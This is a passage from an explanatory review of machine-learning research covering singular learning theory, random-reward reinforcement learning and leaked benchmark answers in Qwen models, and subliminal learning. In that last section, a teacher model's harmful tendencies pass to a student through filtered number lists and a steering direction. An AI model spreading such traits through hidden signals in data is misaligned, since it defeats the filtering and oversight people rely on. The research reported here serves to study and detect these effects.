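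In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of directions in which the weights have to be right. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction in which the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼ instead of ½, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

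The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the settings that remain about as good as the best one are those within roughly 1/n of the minimum loss. By the rule above, they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The learner favours a solution that fits the data well and fills a large volume, which amounts to favouring the one with the lower value of

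n × loss + λ × log n

where log is the natural logarithm. (This leaves out some smaller terms.) Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 60.

| Examples (n) | Simple solution | Complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 424 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 292 | 653 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 1,199 | 1,199 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 2,115 | 1,691 | Complex |

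The complex solution always fits the data better, but it becomes more probable than the simple one only when this advantage outweighs the penalty for its complexity. The advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty grows only with log n, and they balance at about 54,500 examples. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the advantage and the penalty. The odds go from about 126 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 54,000 examples to about 70 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 55,000.

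This gives a possible reason why learning happens in stages even when the training data stay the same. But engineers train networks with gradient descent, which has only one setting of the weights at a time and moves it according to the local slope. It never compares the volumes of distant solutions, and it could get stuck at the simple one long after a Bayesian learner would have moved on. The number of examples also isn't the same as the number of training steps. In grokking, a network changes its solution while seeing the same examples thousands of times. Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent the main theoretical gap in their approach.

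In practice, researchers treat the area around each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian problem and test whether the results are useful. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates of λ in small transformers changed at about the same times as known stages of learning. This was encouraging, but they matched the changes to the stages only after training had finished.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty squares in which filled squares form a connected path from bottom to top. They predicted, from a measurement based on the theory, that the model would learn about such paths more easily from grids with fewer filled squares. They then trained new models on data weighted towards emptier or fuller grids, and those given emptier grids did learn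 faster. The theory can therefore guide the choice of data in at least one small case, even without a proof that it applies to gradient descent.

### When an example matters

If a model learns in stages, the effect of a training example should depend on the stage. Lee and colleagues used singular learning theory to predict how. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability p to one solution and 1 − p to another. Part of the influence that two examples have on each other is then proportional to

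p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on one example) × (difference in loss on the other)

where each difference is between the two solutions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely but only about 0.01 when one of them has 99% of the probability. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, and most of all for the examples on which the solutions disagree.

They first tested this on a small network that learned the features of various animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At first, a dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example made learning about sparrows harder. The researchers also retrained the network, leaving out an example for only a short time. This made the biggest difference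 when they left it out at the point where its influence was predicted to peak.

A similar trend appeared in a language model with 14 million weights. Induction heads are good at predicting tokens that repeat an earlier pattern. The influence between such tokens began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at about 30,000 steps, and then fell.

Lee and colleagues then trained an even smaller language model, with 3 million weights. For 500 steps, they penalized errors on repeated patterns four times as much as usual, and they tried this at different points in training. Normally, this model formed induction heads at about step 7,000. Applying the larger penalty near the start delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Applying it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, in some cases by about step 5,000.

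All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so the timing of the extra weight must explain why they differed. The experiment shows that more of the relevant data isn't always better, even for the ability those data are supposed to teach. It doesn't show how much the best timing would vary with another seed.

The result is also a problem for methods such as TracIn, which add up an example's effects over the whole run. If an example helps by 3 points early on and hurts by 3 points later, its total is zero, the same as for an example that never had any effect. The total may be accurate for the finished model, but it hides how the example affected the model during training.

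### A test against a known circuit

These measurements would be more useful if they could also show which parts of a model were changing. This is hard to check in a large language model, because researchers need another way to know the right answer. Ji and colleagues therefore chose a task with a well-understood solution and identified the circuit for it before comparing that circuit with the geometry.

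The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [", the next closing bracket has to be "]", because the most recently opened bracket must close first. A program can solve this with a stack, a pile that it adds to and removes from at the top. The researchers used Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. It is only moderately good at the task, with about 61% accuracy. In most of its mistakes, it opens another bracket, which is usually allowed at that point.

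The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one other block of neurons, for a total of 144 components. The researchers intervened on the finished model and found a circuit of 26 components that read the brackets, keep track of the stack and choose the answer. When they removed the information about the stack from the components that write it, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left accuracy at around 60%.

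They then moved each component's weights very slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed. From this they calculated how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights and roughly how many directions the data constrain. The second measure is closer to λ. They compared both measures with the effect of switching the component off.

| What the researchers compared with the effect of switching components off | Rank correlation |
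|---|---|
| Estimate of λ for all 144 components, final checkpoint | 0.64 |
| The same comparison on ordinary text containing brackets | 0.16 |
| Changes in steepness from one checkpoint to the next | 0.51 |
| Changes in the number of constrained directions, 118 components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Changes in the number of constrained directions, 26 components in the circuit | 0.09 |
| Changes in total steepness of the eight first-layer heads, compared with switching all eight off together | 0.03 |

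The 0.51 correlation between a component's steepness and the change in that component mostly reflects a trend that all the components shared. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's steepness with the typical change across the whole model instead, the correlation was 0.50. Steepness could help show when the model was changing, but it was a poor guide to where in the model the change was happening.

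The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not reflect the growing importance of the circuit's components. The researchers think these components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrained, which would not change the number of directions.

The first-layer heads failed for another reason. They can substitute for each other, so switching off one has little effect, but switching off all eight does far more damage than their separate effects suggest. Measuring the heads one at a time misses their joint importance, as it does with duplicate documents.

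Another measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of switching components off, but this is hard to count as independent support for the theory. The measure tracks how much the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker, which is close to a milder version of switching it off.

The study also raised doubts about the usual way of estimating λ in models of this size. This method samples weight settings that are supposed to be close to the trained ones. In Pythia-1B, it moved weights by several times their own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Such estimates cover a much wider region than the one the theory describes. Ji and colleagues avoided this by accepting only changes that left the predictions almost unchanged, but they have tested the approach on only one model and one artificial task.

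The researchers did use the checkpoints to answer a simpler question, which was whether the model's information about the brackets came from training. They tried to read two quantities from the model's internal states, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the distance back to the most recent unclosed bracket, the score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.68 at the end, so the model had learned to represent it. For the number of brackets still open, the score was already 0.86 before training, when the weights were random. The finished model also contains this information, but training did not put it there.

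## Does reinforcement learning create the abilities it appears to produce?

Researchers could read the number of open brackets from Pythia-1B's internal states before training began, so training was not what made the count readable. Whether training created an ability is also a question, on a larger scale, for reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply to a pretrained model. If the model then does much better at mathematics, reinforcement learning may have taught it mathematics or may have brought out what it had already learned.

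### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers, for example by comparing them with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, credit this method with driving the development of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

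1. The model writes several answers to the same question, choosing its tokens partly at random.
2. The program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes every token in the answers with positive advantages more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

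Suppose a model gives four answers to 17 + 25 and only one of them is 42. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the natural explanation is that the model learned to reason from rewards that showed which lines of reasoning lead to right answers. If so, rewards unrelated to the right answers should not raise the score.

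### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Alibaba built for mathematics. They varied what earned a reward and measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They reported large gains from every kind of reward they tested.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
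|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The coin toss works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model goes through the same training, but its rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. This still produced almost three quarters of the improvement, so only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the rewards being correct.

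Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If the rewards are random and nothing else in training depends on the checking program, replacing that program with any other, even one that marks every right answer wrong, would not change the possible training runs or their probabilities. The improvement in Qwen's accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the checking program, such as its pretrained weights or the wording of the questions.

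Unlike Qwen, Llama models from Meta and OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

Part of Qwen's gain came from a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reported that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, they should show that the training beats a standard prompt, such as one with a few worked examples, because a better prompt requires no training.

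Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found the same problem with Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that developers wrap around each question. The pretrained model had never learned to use this template and did much worse with it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning disappeared when they compared the trained model with the pretrained model answering without the template. Training had largely taught the model to answer well with the template.

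### Leaked questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. One problem began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, continued with the original wording, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then solved the problem, while Llama made up a different one.

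When given only part of each question from LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions word for word and answered only 2% correctly. So it couldn't simply have been guessing how mathematics problems usually continue.

The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, using whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems at a time and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both 5-step and 10-step problems. With random rewards, any improvement was small and unstable, and it faded on the longer problems. When they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

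Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards come from leaked problems, not from Qwen's strength in mathematics. Their test for leakage is convincing, but their comparison with new arithmetic problems is less so, because those problems are also of a different kind from the ones in MATH-500. Many have long decimal answers, so the researchers had to reward answers that were close to correct. A fairer test would use new problems similar to those in MATH-500.

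If leakage had let Qwen memorise many of the answers, it is not obvious why it needed reinforcement learning to produce them, or how rewards assigned by coin toss could help.

### Looking for the memorised answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with one trained on spurious rewards, focusing on problems that only the trained model got right. They treated these problems as leaked.

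They first copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see which parts restored the right answers. The feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately, mattered more than the attention heads. Together with other measurements, this suggested that the model begins to retrieve a memorised answer in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. Later layers seemed to adapt to this signal.

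The researchers then restored the original weights in those three blocks. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked problems fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on another benchmark, MinervaMath. On the new problems in LiveMathBench, it stayed at 70%. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between internal activity and right answers, because changing the blocks lowered accuracy on the supposedly leaked problems but not on the new ones.

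In a more selective experiment, they trained a detector to recognise signs of leakage in layer 19, and weakened 50 neurons there only when the detector responded. It responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that training had turned from wrong to right, and weakening the neurons made 19 of those 128 answers wrong again. The detector responded to none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

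The other 109 successes remained after the intervention. Some may depend on memories that the intervention didn't affect, and others may not depend on memory at all. The researchers' definition also counts a problem as leaked if training merely taught the model to present its answer properly. In the experiment with the three blocks, the original model got 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 problems right, although the researchers had chosen them because it got them wrong earlier, so presumably some detail of the test had changed. The original model must already have been able to produce many of these answers.

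On LiveMathBench, random rewards produced a small gain, and Qwen improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suspect that training improved the format of the answers or brought out ability the model already had. Their circuit helps explain how Qwen retrieves an answer, but not how random rewards make retrieval more likely.

### Does the algorithm favour old habits?

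With random rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates to the weights should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) proposes that a safeguard called clipping keeps them from cancelling completely.

Clipping discourages large changes to a token's probability. The algorithm divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and checks whether this ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only penalties still affect the token's probability, so the average update lowers it. Below 0.8, only rewards still affect it, so the average update raises it.

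Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a token that starts at a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token's probability can fall below its lower limit and get pushed back up, but it never gets pushed back down because it can't exceed the upper limit. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its probability can cross either. Over many updates, a model's most likely behaviors should therefore become even more likely.

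Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, although nothing runs the code. Shao and colleagues found that the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. If Qwen is more often right when it reasons this way, strengthening the habit would raise its score, while a model with less useful habits would gain nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by turning clipping off. In repeated runs with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, so the gains don't require clipping. They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

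The calculation is less persuasive than the runs with clipping turned off, because a small bias can outweigh much larger noise. Ordinary pushes point in random directions, so 10,000 of them, each of size 17, would typically add up to about 1,700. If 10,000 corrections of size 1 all pointed the same way, they would add up to 10,000.

Another possible explanation is that training makes a model more strongly favor the answers it was already most likely to give. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is low when a model nearly always makes the same choice. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that scores could improve either way. On harder training problems, falling entropy could leave a model strongly favoring wrong answers.

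Their explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong. A Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although training without clipping later became unstable. A smaller, weaker Qwen model improved little. The Llama result shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out leakage, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1.

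They also offer a formula. Suppose n of a group of 16 answers are right. Random rewards then reduce the total advantage of the right answers, compared with correct rewards, by an average of

n × (16 − n) ÷ 16

The loss is 4 with 8 right answers and 1.75 with 14, so it is smaller for a stronger model. But correct rewards would have given the right answers a total advantage of the same size, n × (16 − n) ÷ 16, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models have steadier training runs, but not why any model improves.

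### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Pretraining covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and was followed by mid-training, a shorter stage that used a selected mixture of higher-quality data. The researchers tested the checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

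In one experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. Within each comparison, both checkpoints received the same answers with the same rewards.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Accuracy before training | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
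|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, even from the weaker checkpoint's answers. The number of wrong answers that happened to get rewarded was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference alone, and something about the starting weights must have mattered.

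The starting score doesn't fully capture this difference. Two pretraining checkpoints, at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%. The researchers trained each four times with correct rewards. The earlier checkpoint never exceeded 8.5%, while the later one reached 55% in its best run and between 16.5% and 33.5% in the others. With random rewards, neither exceeded 4.5%. The extra pretraining had prepared the model to learn arithmetic without yet improving its answers, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats had learned the maze before food rewards led them to show it.

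The gains from random rewards were also unreliable. None of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints ended with at least 50% accuracy, compared with 15 of 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints. The average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, depending on the mid-training checkpoint. Reporting only the best run would be misleading, and picking that run would require the correct answers, which the random rewards left out.

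The scores also depend on how the scoring program reads answers. It accepted a correct number even if the model ignored the requested layout. Under a stricter rule, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Some untrained models also answered the question and then invented a new one, so the program took a number from the wrong place. For one OLMo-3 checkpoint, ignoring everything after the first answer raised accuracy from 15.5% to 53%. Training that only taught a model to stop writing after its answer could therefore look like a large improvement in arithmetic.

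The prompt also mattered. The researchers replaced the training questions with meaningless random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy started at 20.5%. It rose by more than 10 points in 4 of 32 runs, reaching 68.5% in the best one, but the average run ended slightly worse than it began. When the researchers also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to bring out mathematical behaviour, which the random updates occasionally strengthen.

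Mao and colleagues call the amount a model can improve under given training conditions its "reachability". Reachability is useful to measure, but it doesn't explain what changed inside OLMo-2 between the two checkpoints. The researchers acknowledge that the gains may come from something as shallow as a better way of producing answers the model could already find.

### One attempt or many

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones appear more often. The second is called elicitation. To tell them apart, researchers often let the original model try each problem many times. If its chance of success on a problem is p, and its attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

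1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96). If reinforcement learning raises its chance of success on one attempt from 5% to 96%, the trained model may only be doing in one attempt what the original could do in 64.

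An average accuracy of 5% doesn't guarantee that a model will solve more problems if it gets more attempts. If it always solves the same one problem in 20 and never solves the others, it will solve only 5% of the problems however many attempts it gets.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved a wider range of problems when given many.

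For example, suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the original solves 5% on average. From 18 attempts on, the original does better, and with 64 it solves about 96% while the trained model still solves 60%. Training has made the model much more reliable on some problems, but it no longer solves others that it sometimes solved before.

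This result fits elicitation well, but pass@k can give a model too much credit. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Guessing or faulty reasoning can also produce the right answer to mathematics problems whose answers are small whole numbers. For a pass@k score to count as evidence of ability, some of the successful attempts should contain sound reasoning.

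### Evidence that correct rewards add something

In Wu and colleagues' experiment with new arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Training on random rewards never achieved this. But 16 attempts could easily have missed abilities that the original model rarely shows, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts only 15% of the time.

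In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual. They reported that it could solve some kinds of problem on which the original model failed at every attempt. This is harder to explain as elicitation, though repeated failure doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success.

Correct rewards also mattered much more in Mao and colleagues' experiments than in the Qwen experiments. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy on arithmetic by an average of 79.5 points, while random ones raised it by 4.3, though one other training setting differed between these runs. On questions about invented people and cities, an early checkpoint went from 3% to about 97% with correct rewards, but only to 26% at best with random ones. Guessing among the four cities would give 25%, so the checkpoint probably scored 3%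 at first because it failed to give usable answers. Learning the format can explain a rise to about 25%, but not the further rise to 97%.

Even so, these rewards can't have taught arithmetic from nothing. Each run had 500 updates with four answers each, or 2,000 rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so together they carried at most 250 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. That is enough to help the model choose between methods it has partly learned, but hardly enough to describe how to understand a word problem and work out the answer. Consistent with this, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from very early in pretraining gained only 0.4 points from correct rewards.

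Longer training can do more, because the model writes new answers after each update. Suppose a problem requires two unusual steps, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the first step until the model almost always takes it, the chance of solving the harder problem rises to about one in a thousand. This is Neander's argument about cumulative selection, applied to a single model's answers. Mao and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Donovan Clay and others in which rewards for intermediate progress made learning possible when rewards for the final answer alone had failed.

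Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or elicits one depends partly on what counts as having the ability. If a model must succeed reliably to have it, then a model that succeeds 5% of the time doesn't, and training that raises the rate to 90% creates the ability. But that model could already carry out every step of the task, and training mostly taught it to do so consistently, so "elicitation" is also a reasonable word. It is much less reasonable when the original chance of success was one in a million and the model had to learn the steps one at a time. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so reporting the success rate before training, the number of attempts and the success rate afterwards is more informative than choosing a label.

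### What the rewards deserve credit for

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but most of the gain did not depend on the rewards being correct. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows the total gain, while measuring the effect of correct rewards requires comparing them with random ones. Researchers who made only the first comparison could easily conclude that correct rewards caused the gain.

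Researchers discovered this mistake without having to look inside the network. The coin-toss run showed that most of the gain didn't need correct rewards, and better prompts showed that some of it didn't need training. Tests on other models and new problems showed that the result didn't generalise. Wu and colleagues found even the memorisation by giving the model unfinished questions and reading its replies.

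The internal analysis added information about individual answers. A model can give the same correct solution by working out the problem or by recalling a memorized answer, and a benchmark score counts both as successes. Yan and colleagues weakened a suspected memory circuit while the model was answering and saw which solutions disappeared. The loss of 19 solutions was direct evidence that the model depended on that circuit for them, which neither the coin tosses nor the overall scores could have provided.

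## How can a trait pass from one model to another through unrelated data?

Rewards assigned by coin toss could improve Qwen's mathematics, although they carried no information about the right answers. Training text can also have effects that seem unrelated to its content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model with a preference for owls could pass that preference to another model trained on lists of numbers the first had written. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

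### Owls from numbers

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (an instruction that comes before every conversation) telling it that it loves owls. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and throw away any reply that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

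Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the main figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher wrote numbers but had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

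Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model. For example, lists of numbers from GPT-4.1 did not make a Qwen model prefer owls. If the lists had contained a code for "owl" that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it too.

Capabilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the researchers removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the answers reached 44.1%, while a control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6%. The ability did not pass to Nemotron, a model from another family, which scored 9.5%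 against 9.3% for its control, although direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Researchers could make these comparisons without knowing how the text carried the trait, just as Darwin could show that traits are inherited without knowing how. The two students' training texts differed only in which teacher wrote them, so the teacher's trait caused the difference between the students. Someone who accepts the Russo-Williamson thesis would also want evidence that a suitable mechanism exists. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that provides some.

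### A small step towards the teacher

Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that further training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes as each weight changes. For a small d,

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ Jd

The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is −2JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One update therefore changes the student's weights by

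step = 2 × learning rate × JᵀJd

The inner product of two lists multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It is positive if the lists point in broadly the same direction. For the step and d, it is

d · step = 2 × learning rate × dᵀJᵀJd = 2 × learning rate × (length of Jd)²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If Jd is zero, the two models give the same outputs and the student doesn't move. The argument holds for any inputs, so it applies to lists of numbers as well as essays about owls.

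The two-weight network that computes w₁a + w₂b shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. The teacher and student both start with two weights of 0.5, and the teacher's then change to 0.6 and 0.4. The student takes one training step towards the teacher's answer to 2 + 3, at a learning rate of 0.01, which changes its weights to 0.496 and 0.494. The student's weights are now closer to the teacher's overall, although the first has moved further away.

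| Question | Original answer | Teacher's answer | Student's answer after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 (used in training) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.474 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.494 |
| 1 + 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.496 |

The inner product is 0.0002, which is positive, as the theorem requires. The student has become more like the teacher on 0 + 1, a question it never trained on, but less like the teacher on 1 + 0. The theorem is about the weights as a whole, so it can't guarantee that any particular trait will pass.

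The theorem also covers only one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with a more complicated update rule. It doesn't give the size of the effect. In the owl experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so d is zero and the theorem doesn't apply directly.

Cloud and colleagues also built a small example that fits the assumptions better. A network has ten outputs for recognising digits and some extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher trains on the digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, but a student with different starting weights doesn't. Madl (2026) studied this example further in *Channel Location Constrains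 the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

Madl measured how closely the student's first update matched the direction of d. Across 54 kinds of noise, this measurement had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's final accuracy. Madl expected another kind of noise, made only of fine detail, to transfer little. But the measurement predicted 81.5% accuracy before the student began training, and the student reached 82.5%.

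### Which numbers carry the signal?

The theorem doesn't identify which features of a list push the student towards owls. Amir Zur and colleagues suggested that the cause is entangled tokens, where making one token more likely also makes an unrelated one more likely. This can happen because a language model has far more tokens than its last internal state has dimensions, so tokens have to share directions. In one model, raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls might therefore write "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learns to do the same would come to favour owls more.

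Simon Schrodi and colleagues then left the entangled tokens out of training, and the trait still passed. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. If an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would both write 389 next, but the first would follow it with 412 and the second with 415, only the last number distinguishes them. Transfer mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded these places from the loss. This is good evidence about where the signal is in the data, though it partly had to be true, because a student can learn little about which teacher wrote a number if every teacher would have written it.

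Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found more evidence against entangled tokens as the main carrier. They trained students on numbers from teachers with 30 different favourites in each of several categories, such as colours and animals, and measured how much each student's liking for every favourite changed. Two scores based on entanglement correlated with these changes at between −0.13 and 0.28, while a score based on the teacher's internal states correlated at 0.35 to 0.80.

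Part of the difficulty is that "entangled" can mean different things. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four meanings: an animal and a number become more likely together, their entries in the output layer point in similar directions, a researcher can read the animal from the model's internal state, or that state controls the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

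### A direction inside the model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked inside the teacher model for what carries the trait. They recorded the teacher's internal state with an instruction to love an animal and with a neutral instruction, then averaged the difference over many prompts. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour.

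Students acquired almost none of the trait when this direction was removed from the teacher while it wrote numbers, even though the teacher still had the instruction. Replacing the instruction with the vector was enough to pass the trait on. The students had learned a similar direction of their own, and undoing the change along it removed over half of the effect.

These experiments suggest how numbers can carry a preference. Adding the vector gives the teacher a preference for owls and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, and so acquire the preference too. This also helps explain transfer from a prompted teacher, which the theorem doesn't cover. Adding a constant vector to a layer has the same effect as changing its biases, the constant weights it adds to its output, so an instruction that works like a vector is close to a small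 change in weights.

The account can predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and those whose vectors worked best on the original model also tended to transfer best, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor training on the numbers had any effect. The account may also explain why the two models must be the same, since the vector's side effects on numbers differ from one model to another.

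Two other studies are consistent with this explanation. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from very noisy evidence, which would explain why experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students matched the teacher's internal state on only some randomly chosen dimensions. Students that matched 500 or more dimensions acquired nearly the teacher's full bias, and the effect largely disappeared only when they matched a single dimension. A direction spread over many dimensions would produce this result.

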